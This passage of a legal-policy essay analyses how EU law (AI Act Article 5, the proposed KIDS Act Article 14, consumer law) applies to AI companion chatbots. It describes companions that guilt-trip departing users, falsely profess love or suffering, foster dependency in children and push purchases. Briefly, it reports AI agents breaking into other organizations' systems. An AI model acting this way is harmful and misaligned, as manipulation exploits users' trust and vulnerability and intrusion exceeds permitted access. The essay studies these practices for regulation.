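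Emotional claims raise a further difficulty, which the guidelines do not discuss. A notice that a companion is an AI corrects the belief that it is human, but not the belief that it loves the user or suffers when the user leaves, because a person can accept that the companion is software and still believe that it has feelings.

A notice that the system has no known feelings would be more relevant, but a character that keeps professing love would contradict it many times a day. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's doubt about labels also applies, because users may believe the notice and still respond emotionally. The recital allows for this by referring to people who recognize a technique but cannot resist it.

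### Where persuasion ends

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a persuasive system may appeal to feelings as well as reason if it is open about its aims and how it works, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. An AI running coach that tells a tired user "You'll be proud of yourself tomorrow" seems lawful, especially if the user signed up to be pushed.

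Users' consent can keep a technique from counting as manipulative. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal methods, which is not manipulative if it is transparent and users freely choose it. By the same logic, the maker of an AI companion would be in a stronger position if simulated affection were an option that users knowingly switched on, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. But consent to an affectionate character would not obviously cover a plea that interferes with leaving, because a user could want the affection without wanting the character to make it harder to leave.

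Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with the applicable law. A practice that breaches consumer or data protection law loses that protection, but it does not automatically breach Article 5.

The Commission discusses several systems that engage with people's emotions or advise them on their wellbeing. Some fall outside the ban because they only persuade, and others because they are unlikely to cause enough harm.

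| Example | Commission's assessment |
|---|---|
| A companion app uses emotional cues to make users dependent and encourage addiction-like use | Potentially causes significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour |
| A companion's humanlike design makes it more engaging, without other practices likely to cause serious harm or dependency | Outside the ban |
| A system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers pricier products when they are most likely to buy | Manipulation |
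| A system openly analyses customers' emotions to improve support | Persuasion |
| A music service detects listeners' moods and recommends songs, but limits depressing ones | Outside the ban, because significant harm is unlikely |
| A wellbeing chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous amounts of exercise | Banned, even if the provider did not intend it |

### A decision the person would not have taken

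The European Commission requires a technique to have a substantial effect on behaviour, so merely nudging someone is not enough. It defines appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in a person's ability to decide freely and with the relevant information. That information includes how the AI system may be affecting the person's behaviour. Someone who stays in a chat because the AI companion seems hurt, without knowing that its replies tend to delay people's departure, arguably lacks that information.

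The Commission looks to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for the meaning of material distortion. Under that directive, an authority must prove only that a practice was likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The AI Act test is similar, but authorities usually consider an average member of the group that the system affects. If the manipulation is highly personalized, they may consider its effect on a particular individual. This could matter a great deal for companion chatbots, because a plea to stay that would barely delay an average adult might work on a user who has told the chatbot that her father left without saying goodbye.

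The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. The Commission describes a chatbot designed to make distortion its objective, using advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into seriously harmful purchases. For the wellbeing chatbot in the table, distortion is only an effect. Its provider wants to help people live healthily, but the ban applies because the provider could expect some users to follow dangerous advice and did not take suitable precautions.

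It is harder to determine what counts as a decision. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the person takes one, and the Commission interprets this broadly enough to include behaving in a way the person otherwise would not have. The Commission also says that interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs may be an impairment, but it doesn't say that a change in feeling is enough by itself. If a user becomes very fond of a companion but spends the same time and money and sees the same friends, there may be no distorted decision. The ban differs most on this point from the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, which treats a misplaced emotion as a design flaw in itself.

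### Significant harm, including slow harm

The Act does not define significant harm. Recital 29 refers to important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and the Commission's guidelines cover all three. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission suggests looking at:

- how severe it is, and whether different kinds of harm combine
- the context and the cumulative effect of repeated actions
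- its scale and intensity
- how vulnerable the affected people are
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed

Harm from a companion is likely to build up slowly, through lost sleep, neglected friendships or growing anxiety when the app is unavailable. The European Commission lists cumulative effects as a factor under Article 5(1)(a), citing the recital's mention of harm that accumulates over time, and observes that psychological harm may accumulate without being apparent at first. A company could argue that slow harm counts only under Article 5(1)(b), because the recital mentions it just after discussing the exploitation of vulnerable groups, which is the subject of that provision. The Commission also says that the timing of harm does not matter, for instance with addiction-like behaviour, as long as the harm is reasonably likely, so an authority does not have to wait for it to occur.

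The Commission considers short-term, reversible effects less significant unless they occur frequently. For example, a year of bad nights could damage someone's health, even though a single one is trivial.

The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission also insists that the effect on individuals be material and significant in each case. A regulator therefore could not establish harm simply by adding up one wasted minute from each of ten million users.

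In the summary of its report with BEUC, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique objects that the ban's requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and recommends that the Act recognize damage from dependency without also requiring physical harm. This misdescribes the rules, because neither Article 5(1)(a) nor the guidelines require physical harm, and the Commission lists psychological harm as a separate type.

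The clinic is more careful in the body of the report. It notes that the 2021 proposal expressly mentioned psychological harm and the final Article does not, but concludes that the final wording can still cover several kinds of harm, including psychological harm. It objects to the word "significant," which it finds excessive for psychological harm because it allows manipulation below a threshold. The clinic describes the law accurately on this point, as the Commission states that manipulative systems unlikely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the ban, though other EU laws still apply to them.

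The practical worry behind the complaint is reasonable. The Commission concedes that psychological harm is harder to measure, and its example of a harmful AI companion ends with suicidal behaviour and a risk to other people. If authorities required harm that severe, they would ignore users who are miserable and dependent but not in danger.

In its guidelines, the European Commission gives an example of a harmless AI companion, but the example covers only a companion that is unlikely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency." This implies that dependency can stop a companion from counting as harmless even if no user is suicidal. The Commission also names dependency as a psychological harm when it discusses children, but it does not specify how much dependency is too much for an adult.

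### The guilt-tripping companion

The guilt-tripping companion begs for five more minutes when a user says goodbye. This fits the Commission's description of manipulation well, even though it isn't subliminal, because it takes advantage of the moment of parting and most people's reluctance to hurt someone. The companion's claim that it will be lonely is misleading, so a regulator could also call the technique deceptive. The maker could hardly defend the plea as lawful persuasion, because it gives the user no accurate information and mainly serves the company's interest in longer sessions.

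A better defence would be that users can resist. Many people who chatted with Jessie answered the plea politely, repeated that they were leaving, and left. The ban does not require a technique to work on everyone, but an authority would need evidence that the technique substantially reduces some users' freedom to decide.

The farewell experiments provide unusually direct evidence that manipulative replies change users' decisions to stay in a conversation, but that evidence is incomplete. An extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot looks more like the minor influence that the Commission treats as outside the ban. A regulator would have a stronger case if users had grown attached to a companion over months, stayed up late because of its pleas and later regretted it. Since the companion adapts to each user, the regulator could examine its effect on those people individually.

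The case is weakest on significant harm, which the farewell experiments did not measure. The law requires only that harm be reasonably likely, but the European Commission expects an objective assessment that draws on scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. An authority might find some of this evidence in the company's own records, such as how often users stay after a plea, whether they stay later at night as the months pass, and whether they spend more.

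The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by something unknown in a person's private life. The company would probably rely on this exclusion and argue that users' problems began before they downloaded the app. This defence is less convincing for a companion app that people confide in. If a user has told the app that he is depressed and has stopped seeing his friends, the provider can't easily claim that the problem lay outside his interactions with the system.

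The case might be easier to make for paying users, since financial harm also counts. Someone who keeps an expensive subscription because the character begs him not to leave has made an identifiable decision with a measurable cost. The loss would still have to be significant for that person, and a typical monthly fee probably isn't, unless he has very little money or the app keeps persuading him to buy more.

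### The feeling-claiming companion

The companion that professes love and suffering is easier to classify as deceptive. Misleading information is enough, even if nobody can prove it false, and a flat statement that the system suffers conveys more certainty than the evidence supports. The exception for occasional invented answers would not help a maker whose product repeats the claim every day as the basis of the relationship. A roleplay app would have a stronger defense if it made clear that its characters' feelings were fiction, but this companion gives no such notice.

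Article 5(1)(a)'s decision requirement is hard to meet when a companion claims to have feelings. Unlike a plea to stay when the user says goodbye, "I love you" in ordinary conversation is not aimed at a particular choice. A regulator would have to identify something the user did because of the claim, such as renewing a subscription, turning down an invitation from friends or following the companion's advice over a doctor's. It would then have to show that the user would have acted differently with an equally warm companion that made no claim to feelings. In most real cases, the effect of the claim would be mixed up with the effects of the companion's memory, flattery and constant availability.

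SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique is more confident, arguing that AI companions already violate Article 5(1)(a) because their design and functions manipulate and deceive users, change their behaviour and cause significant harm. This may be true of particular products, but the clinic infers harm from the technique too readily when it makes the claim about companions in general. Its tests used invented users, so they could not show what a real user decided as a result. The Commission also does not regard the whole category as banned, since it gives an example of a companion that is humanlike and engaging but lawful.

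The case for harm is somewhat stronger against the companion that claims to have feelings than against the one that guilt-trips users, because the first closely resembles the Commission's example of a harmful companion app. In that example, humanlike features and emotional cues influence users' feelings and make them emotionally dependent. A regulator could cite this example to argue that serious dependency is a foreseeable result of the design. It would still need evidence about the particular product, because the example is only an illustration and, under the guidelines, each case is assessed individually.

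The ban also covers harm to other people, so it could apply if a user claims that a companion's professed suffering led him to harm someone else. A possible example is a parent who neglects a child to comfort a supposedly desperate chatbot. Whether harm to the AI itself could ever count is a separate question, which matters more for designs that hide feelings than for those that feign them.

### Fines and enforcement

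A company that breaches Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which include many makers of companion apps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so a user or consumer group could start a case without having been harmed.

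Who handles the complaint depends on how the company built the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also puts the office in charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other companies.

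A national authority would therefore normally supervise a start-up that rents its language model from another firm. The AI Office would supervise a model developer's own companion, as well as Snapchat's My AI, because Snapchat is a very large platform. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

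In a case about emotional cues, the AI Office can inspect business premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works, and require it to keep relevant documents and data. These powers could reveal the instructions and training records that outside auditors cannot see. Instead of imposing a fine, the AI Office can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, so a companion's maker might settle a case by agreeing to remove the pleas. A company that refuses to cooperate risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

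The enforcement that has made news so far concerns matters other than this ban. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. In October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented these requests as a first test of the Act.

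Those requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Anyone bringing a case about an AI companion's emotional appeals would have little precedent to follow.

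### The 2026 amendment

The July 2026 regulation also changed Article 5 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers those that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council explained that AI systems producing such material had come into widespread use since they adopted the original Act.

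The new bans show another way the EU could have treated emotional manipulation. A provider breaches them if its system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. Authorities do not have to prove a distorted decision or significant harm, and they do not have to debate the word "purposefully" when outputs are unintended.

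A ban of this form on AI companions that plead with departing users would remove the main obstacles in both cases. Lawmakers would have to define which messages are forbidden, which is harder for pleas than for intimate images. The ban would surely cover "Wait, please don't go!", but lawmakers would have to decide whether it also covers "I'll miss you."

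## Vulnerable users and emotional dependency

Lawmakers can define a ban by whom it protects when forbidden messages are hard to list. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does this by banning AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The fines and supervising authorities are the same as under Article 5(1)(a).

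A regulator has less to prove under Article 5(1)(b) than under Article 5(1)(a). FPF's list of conditions for Article 5(1)(b) does not include a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a 13-year-old boy that it loves him, and he stops seeing his friends over the next few months. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to show that the chatbot impaired his judgement and led him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. The change in his behaviour could be enough under Article 5(1)(b), provided that the chatbot exploited his age and that significant harm was likely.

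### Lonely, grieving or in love

The Commission's guidelines define vulnerability broadly, to include "cognitive, emotional, physical, and other forms of susceptibility," as quoted in the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But an emotional weakness counts only if it results from one of the three grounds in Article 5(1)(b), because the list is closed. The 2021 proposal did not include social or economic situation as a ground, and the European Parliament had it added.

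Recital 29 suggests a narrower meaning of "social situation" than the everyday one, which would include loneliness. Its examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may also qualify, but it excludes loneliness and "grievance," by which it probably means grief, because anyone can experience them regardless of social or economic position. It adds that Article 5(1)(a) may still cover the exploitation of either.

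The Court of Justice could take a different view. Companion chatbots are better placed to exploit loneliness than any other weakness, and years of isolation may leave a person less able to resist than a month of unemployment would. But the word "specific" must exclude some situations. If loneliness counted, a large share of companion chatbot users would belong to a protected group, and a company could rarely tell which users those were.

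Being in love with a chatbot fits the grounds listed in Article 5(1)(b) even less well. Anyone can fall in love, so the Commission's reasoning about loneliness applies too. The susceptibility is also one that the product created. A company could therefore make an adult fall in love with a character and use that love to sell upgrades without breaching Article 5(1)(b), unless the user was also vulnerable on one of the listed grounds. A regulator would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) instead.

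Many lonely people do qualify on another ground. The results below are inferences from the Act and the guidelines, applied to invented users.

| User of a companion chatbot | Possible ground | Does Article 5(1)(b) protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| A lonely office worker of 35 | None | No |
| A woman of 50 whose husband died three months ago | None, unless her grief becomes a long-term mental impairment | Not at first |
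| A man in love with his companion | None | No |
| A man with severe long-term depression | Disability | Probably |
| A recent migrant who knows nobody in the country | Social situation | Arguably |
| A man of 82 whose judgement has declined | Age, and perhaps disability | Probably |
| A girl of 14 | Age | Yes |

The personas that SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique invented for its chatbot tests divide in a similar way. Anna, a minor, is clearly protected. Maya, who sought advice on domestic violence, might argue that abuse had put her in a specific social situation. Mark, who wanted a girlfriend, fits none of the grounds, even though Replika pressured him to buy.

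The system must exploit a user's vulnerability, and merely having vulnerable users is not enough. According to Arthur Cox, exploiting a vulnerability means using it in a way that harms the group and differs clearly from lawful practice. The maker of the guilt-tripping companion could reply that its pleas work on everyone and therefore don't exploit anyone's age or disability. A regulator could answer by showing that the pleas keep children or people with depression talking longer than other users. The farewell experiments can't provide that comparison because they included only adults and did not study people with depression separately.

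### How the guidelines treat children

The Commission's examples of exploitation include addictive reward schedules and an AI toy that keeps children playing by encouraging them to complete ever riskier challenges. AI toys, games and learning apps that generally benefit children fall outside the ban. The guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. This example is useful for cases about AI companions because the harm is financial and the product is presented as a source of support.

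According to 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, the Commission's guidelines also flag systems that mimic human interaction as particularly harmful to children, because they may foster emotional dependency. This warning does not amount to a ban on such systems. 5Rights, a children's rights organization, has some reason to present the guidelines as strict, since it had proposed several of the provisions that the Commission adopted.

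FPF notes that risks that might be acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for children. A regulator might therefore treat a few months of dependence as significant harm to a 12-year-old, even if it would not for an adult. The regulator would still have to prove that the harm was likely and that the system's exploitation of the child's age would cause it. The Commission's proposal of September 2026 would remove most of that burden.

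### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

Article 14 would impose duties on providers of AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors. These providers would have to:

- avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- refrain by default from using information from a minor's past conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
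- assess the risks before releasing the system and monitor them afterwards
- let parents enable and control a child's access

Further rules would apply to chatbots inside social networks, video-sharing platforms and games. Roeingh explains that providers could not activate these chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make it easy to opt out. A product like Snapchat's My AI would have to follow these rules as well as the general ones.

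The proposal defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately, but Roeingh considers the distinction legally unimportant because the same duties apply to both. Whether a product meets either definition matters more, since one that meets neither would have no duties under Article 14. Roeingh expects the boundaries to be hard to predict.

There is good reason for legal limits to cover general chatbots, because a law limited to products sold as companions would miss many people who use AI for companionship. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, reports a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, in which 78% named ChatGPT as a tool they used. A Virginia commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that policymakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from technology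 and design features that both share.

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the duties would apply by default unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise compliance. Adults who declined to prove their age would presumably get the version for minors, in which the companion would not remember past conversations. A senior EU official quoted in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* confirmed that chatbots would have to use age assurance, which can mean estimating age from behaviour or bank card data instead of checking a document.

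Unlike Article 5(1)(b), the dependency rule does not require distorted behaviour or significant harm. A regulator would have to show only that a design simulates a relationship in a way likely to make minors dependent. It could therefore act on an AI companion's design before any minor was harmed.

The proposed rule is narrower than the Commission's announcement suggested. According to Euractiv, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said when the Commission presented the proposal that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. But Article 14 would not forbid friendliness, or even simulated friendship, as such. A chatbot that chatted warmly with a teenager about her day would comply unless the way it did so was likely to make her dependent.

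The proposal would also let young children use these products. It would generally prohibit children under 13 from holding accounts on certain social media and video services, but it sets no equivalent limit for chatbots and relies on parents to control access. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, doubts that parents know enough to do this. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, 40% of those aged 11 and 12 reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' estimates put the figure at 26%. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

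### When attachment becomes dependency

"Emotional dependencies" is the hardest term in Article 14 to apply. An AI companion that comforts a lonely teenager will probably make the teenager fond of it, and Roeingh argues that the law must distinguish this expected attachment from harmful dependency. A child may return to the same companion, confide in it and feel better without any obvious harm. Cases become doubtful when regular use turns into reliance. Roeingh's warning signs are a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, one that presents itself as irreplaceable, and one that draws the child away from other people.

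All three signs are things the chatbot does, so a regulator could look for them in transcripts. The guilt-tripping companion shows the first sign every time a user says goodbye. If it were accessible to minors, its maker would find it very hard to defend under Article 14.

Roeingh's companion, which tells a lonely child it missed them and encourages them to come back and talk whenever they feel misunderstood, is harder to judge. A kind aunt might do the same. An inspector who read one conversation would find nothing wrong, even if the child was starting to turn to the companion first and to people less often.

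A chatbot that is consistently empathic and agreeable can feel like a friend to a child, even if it never says it misses them. Roeingh points out that this behaviour can arise from how developers train language models, which Article 14 does not expressly address. The provider would still be responsible for a chatbot that had learned to be clingy, because the duty covers "system behaviors" as well as design features. The omission matters more for prevention, because a provider could comply by filtering out clingy replies without changing the training that produced them.

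The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, which makes the risk of dependency harder to assess. A provider with one product for all minors would have to decide which age group to consider when predicting dependency. Designing for the youngest users would be safest, but 17-year-olds would then get a companion suited to 10-year-olds.

"Likely" is no easier to apply. In the British survey, two-thirds of teenage users reported no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with AI. If a provider with a million young users found that its companion had the same effect on 7% of them, dependency would be unlikely for any particular child, but about 70,000 would be affected. Whether a regulator approved the design would depend on whether it considered the typical minor or the total number of children affected.

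Sceptics question whether dependency is the right concern. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, advises lawmakers not to perpetuate an "addiction" narrative or scapegoat sycophancy. It opposes both universal age checks and chatbot bans for minors, and recommends parental controls, digital literacy and more research funding.

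In the French survey, 92% of teenagers who used generative AI said they spent more time than they would like on at least one of the tools. This was more common among users of AI companions (59%) than users of general-purpose tools (45%). Galissaire warns that none of this is evidence of addiction, because wishing one had spent less time is not a diagnosis. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

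ITIF's objection is therefore reasonable as a warning against clinical language, but it is weaker against a rule about design. A lawmaker can object to a chatbot that tells a child "no one else will understand" without believing that the child is addicted.

Providers would have to predict dependency before release, when they have the least evidence. A test lasting a few days would miss an effect that takes months to develop, and a study that deliberately tried to make children dependent would be unethical. The most useful data would come from monitoring after release, but Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the duty to do it. Small firms make many companion apps, so some of the most intimate products could receive the least monitoring.

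### A companion that forgets

The rule on memory is much easier to apply than the rule on dependency. Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot could not by default use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones. Roeingh, citing Recital 32, explains that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information about a child and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also makes the relationship feel continuous, since a companion that recalls yesterday's argument or a favourite song seems to know the user.

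The rule would stop part of the behaviour in Roeingh's example, because a companion without access to yesterday's conversation could not mention that the child had been lonely. The companion could still greet every returning child with "I missed you," which requires no memory, so a regulator would need the dependency rule to stop that greeting.

A chatbot that does not retain past conversations can also put a child in danger. Roeingh describes a child who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening and comes back the next day. If the system has no record of the conversation, it may treat a vague remark as ordinary sadness. The safety exception is meant for such cases and would let the chatbot retain the disclosure.

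The exception is hard to use because a provider has to decide which information safety requires before it knows what the child will say next. An explicit mention of suicide is an easy case. But a child who three days in a row mentions skipping lunch may have an eating disorder that no single conversation reveals. A provider that is cautious about safety would keep so much information that the exception could undo much of the rule, while one more worried about breaching the rule would keep too little.

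Dependency is difficult to detect without memory. A chatbot can't detect that a child's use has grown from twenty minutes a night to four hours unless something compares the sessions. The provider might compare them outside the conversation, because the memory rule concerns what the system uses in later conversations, but it would still need a lawful basis under data protection law to study a child's messages. If the provider then wanted the chatbot to suggest a break or a talk with a parent, it would have to rely on the safety exception.

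Turning memory off by default would also remove some harmless functions from general chatbots. A child who uses one to practise fractions would have to explain every evening which ones they found difficult. The words "by default" suggest that somebody could switch memory on, which would solve this problem, but the effect would then depend on who controlled the setting. A parent might allow memory for schoolwork, while a lonely 15-year-old would have a strong reason to allow it for a companion chatbot.

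### Whether a true feeling would be a defence

The dependency rule applies whether or not the feeling a chatbot displays is real. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a face and a voice because evidence suggests that the chatbot matters morally, and it truthfully tells a 14-year-old that it enjoyed their conversation. She might rely on it as heavily as she would on a system that was lying, and perhaps more heavily if she learned that scientists took its feelings seriously.

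A truthful emotional cue could breach Article 14(1)(a), although the word "simulate" leaves room for dispute. A provider's best argument would be that a system does not "simulate" feelings it really has. But Article 14 concerns the simulation of interpersonal relationships, and a system with real feelings could still imitate human friendship, for instance by implying that it had waited all day for a child when it does not run between conversations. Under the provider's argument, a regulator would also have to decide whether the system was sentient before protecting a child, and a court would probably resist that.

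Article 5(1)(b) does not require a falsehood either. Someone can exploit a child's sympathy with a true statement, as when an unhappy parent tells his daughter that he will be miserable if she goes out. If an expressive AI system said something similar whenever a child tried to leave, the remark could breach the article even if it were true, though a regulator would still have to prove distorted behaviour and likely significant harm.

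McStay would base regulation on confusion instead. He chaired the group that wrote a June 2026 standard on "emulated empathy" for the engineering association IEEE. The standard separates weak empathy, in which a system detects and responds to a person's emotions without feeling anything, from strong empathy, which adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. It treats all current systems as having only weak empathy and identifies blurring the two as the main harm. On this view, a display of care is wrong because it misleads, so a system that had strong empathy could show it.

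McStay's approach is closer to the Emotional Alignment Design Policy, but it might protect children less. The standard recommends explaining weak empathy when a user signs up and repeating the explanation in long sessions. In McStay's own survey, 77% of the teenage users knew that AI cannot feel, yet just over half had confided something serious or important to a chatbot. Knowing this evidently does not stop teenagers from relying on a chatbot, and Article 14 would apply to that reliance whatever they believed.

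Schwitzgebel and Sebo would ban selling children any emotionally misaligned product, including one that hides feelings it may have. But Article 14 would not cover a chatbot that falsely denied having feelings, because a denial is unlikely to make a child dependent.

### Romance in Britain, exits in China

The British government took a narrower approach. In June 2026, alongside its plan to bar under-16s from social media, it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots generally. McStay points out that nobody has defined that phrase. According to the law firm CMS, a later progress statement referred to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction." Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots, which would have to verify that a user was over 18 before enabling such features.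 The government had yet to announce its wider measures on chatbots and was still considering concerns about therapy apps.

If "intimate functionalities" means only sexual ones, the British ban would not necessarily cover companions that guilt-trip users or claim to have feelings, because a chatbot can do both without saying anything explicit. The ban would also miss most of what teenagers do with these products. In McStay's survey, advice was the most common reason for use, and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason. A broader reading could also cover chatbots used as confidants, but lawmakers would then have to decide how much warmth is too much, a problem the drafters of Article 14 also faced.

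In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on human-like AI services for comment. The draft covers adults as well as minors. Providers could not design services to replace users' social contact or induce dependence. They would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to make it easy to leave and not obstruct users who wanted to. This last rule fits companions that guilt-trip departing users better than anything in the AI Act, because a regulator could apply it to a plea to stay without first proving that the user was vulnerable, dependent or harmed.

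## Dark patterns in EU consumer law

The EU already has a rule on easy exits like the one in the Chinese draft, but it covers only contracts. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), a trader may be acting aggressively if it imposes onerous or disproportionate barriers on consumers who want to cancel. The directive covers much more than cancellation, and the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal to replace it, describes it as a "general safety net" that applies before, during and after a sale. The UCPD binds any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere.

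Regulators who use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive do not have to prove significant harm, which is the hardest part of most cases under the AI Act. If a companion chatbot's pleas lead someone to pay for a month's subscription they had decided not to buy, the practice can be unlawful even if the subscription costs only €15 and the user's health is not harmed.

### How the directive works

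A commercial practice can be unfair on any of five grounds.

| Ground | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|
| Blacklist (Annex I) | The trader did something on the list |
| Misleading action | The trader gave false information, or presented true information deceptively, about a matter such as the product's nature, main characteristics or price |
| Misleading omission | The trader left out or obscured information that consumers need |
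| Aggressive practice | The trader significantly impaired consumers' freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence |
| General clause | The trader fell short of professional diligence and materially distorted consumers' economic behaviour |

On every ground except the blacklist, the regulator must also show that the practice was at least likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right. Deciding not to act counts, so a user who lets a subscription continue has made a transactional decision. The Court of Justice has extended the term to decisions directly connected with a purchase, such as entering a shop.

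The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further and includes the decision to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. But the guidance does not bind courts, so a company could still argue that staying in a chat for another five minutes is not an economic decision, particularly if the app is free.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without using or threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities consider factors such as the timing and persistence of the pressure and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The maker of a companion chatbot has a less familiar kind of power than a creditor has over a debtor, because it holds months of a user's confidences and controls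 access to a character the user may love. The directive does not settle whether this power is enough to meet the definition.

### The average consumer and Compass Banca

In EU consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard favours makers of AI companions, because such a consumer would know that a chatbot is software and would not keep paying for it just because it says it is sad.

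A 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice weakened that argument. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian company that offered customers a loan and an unrelated insurance product at the same time. The Court called this "framing." *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the term usually refers to a cognitive bias rather than a sales practice. An Italian court had asked whether the average consumer was still the perfectly rational figure of economic theory.

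According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the Court answered that a well-informed consumer's decisions can still be distorted and that authorities may take cognitive biases into account. But a mere risk of bias does not make a practice unfair. The case note *Case C-646/22 compass banca* (2025) reports that an authority must have "duly established" the distortion in the specific situation, and its subtitle describes the ruling as a "cautious update."

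The ruling helps regulators because it treats what consumers know and how freely they decide as separate questions. Everyone in the farewell experiments knew that Jessie was an AI, but the pleas still kept them in the chat longer. The experiments provide the kind of proof the Court requires, although they measured time spent with an unfamiliar chatbot rather than money spent on a familiar one.

The Court found that offering the two products together was not aggressive in itself, because it did not amount to harassment, coercion or undue influence, though it might be misleading in some circumstances (Lewis Silkin, 2024). By the same reasoning, sad wording on a cancellation screen would not be aggressive merely because it plays on a known bias. A regulator would also have to show that the company had power over the user and applied pressure.

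If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, authorities consider its effect on the average member of that group rather than on the public as a whole. A company that advertises its AI companion to lonely people would therefore have little basis to insist that regulators judge the companion's pleas by their effect on people with many friends. Authorities can also take the perspective of consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them.

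### Item 30 and appeals to pity

Annex I blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Many are tactics used in shops or door-to-door sales, such as ignoring a consumer's request to leave their home. Item 30 forbids traders from explicitly telling consumers that if they do not buy, "the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy."

The blacklist's clearest rule against using pity to sell is strict. A salesman breaks it by telling a customer that he will lose his job unless the customer buys, even if this is true and the customer buys nothing.

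A companion that tells a user it will suffer or vanish if he cancels makes a very similar appeal, but item 30's wording fits it poorly. The trader is the company, and the character is part of what the company sells, so the character's survival is not the trader's job or livelihood. Item 30 also concerns consumers who do not buy, whereas a user who cancels has already bought. A regulator could reply that each monthly renewal is a new purchase, but the threat would still not be to the trader's job or livelihood.

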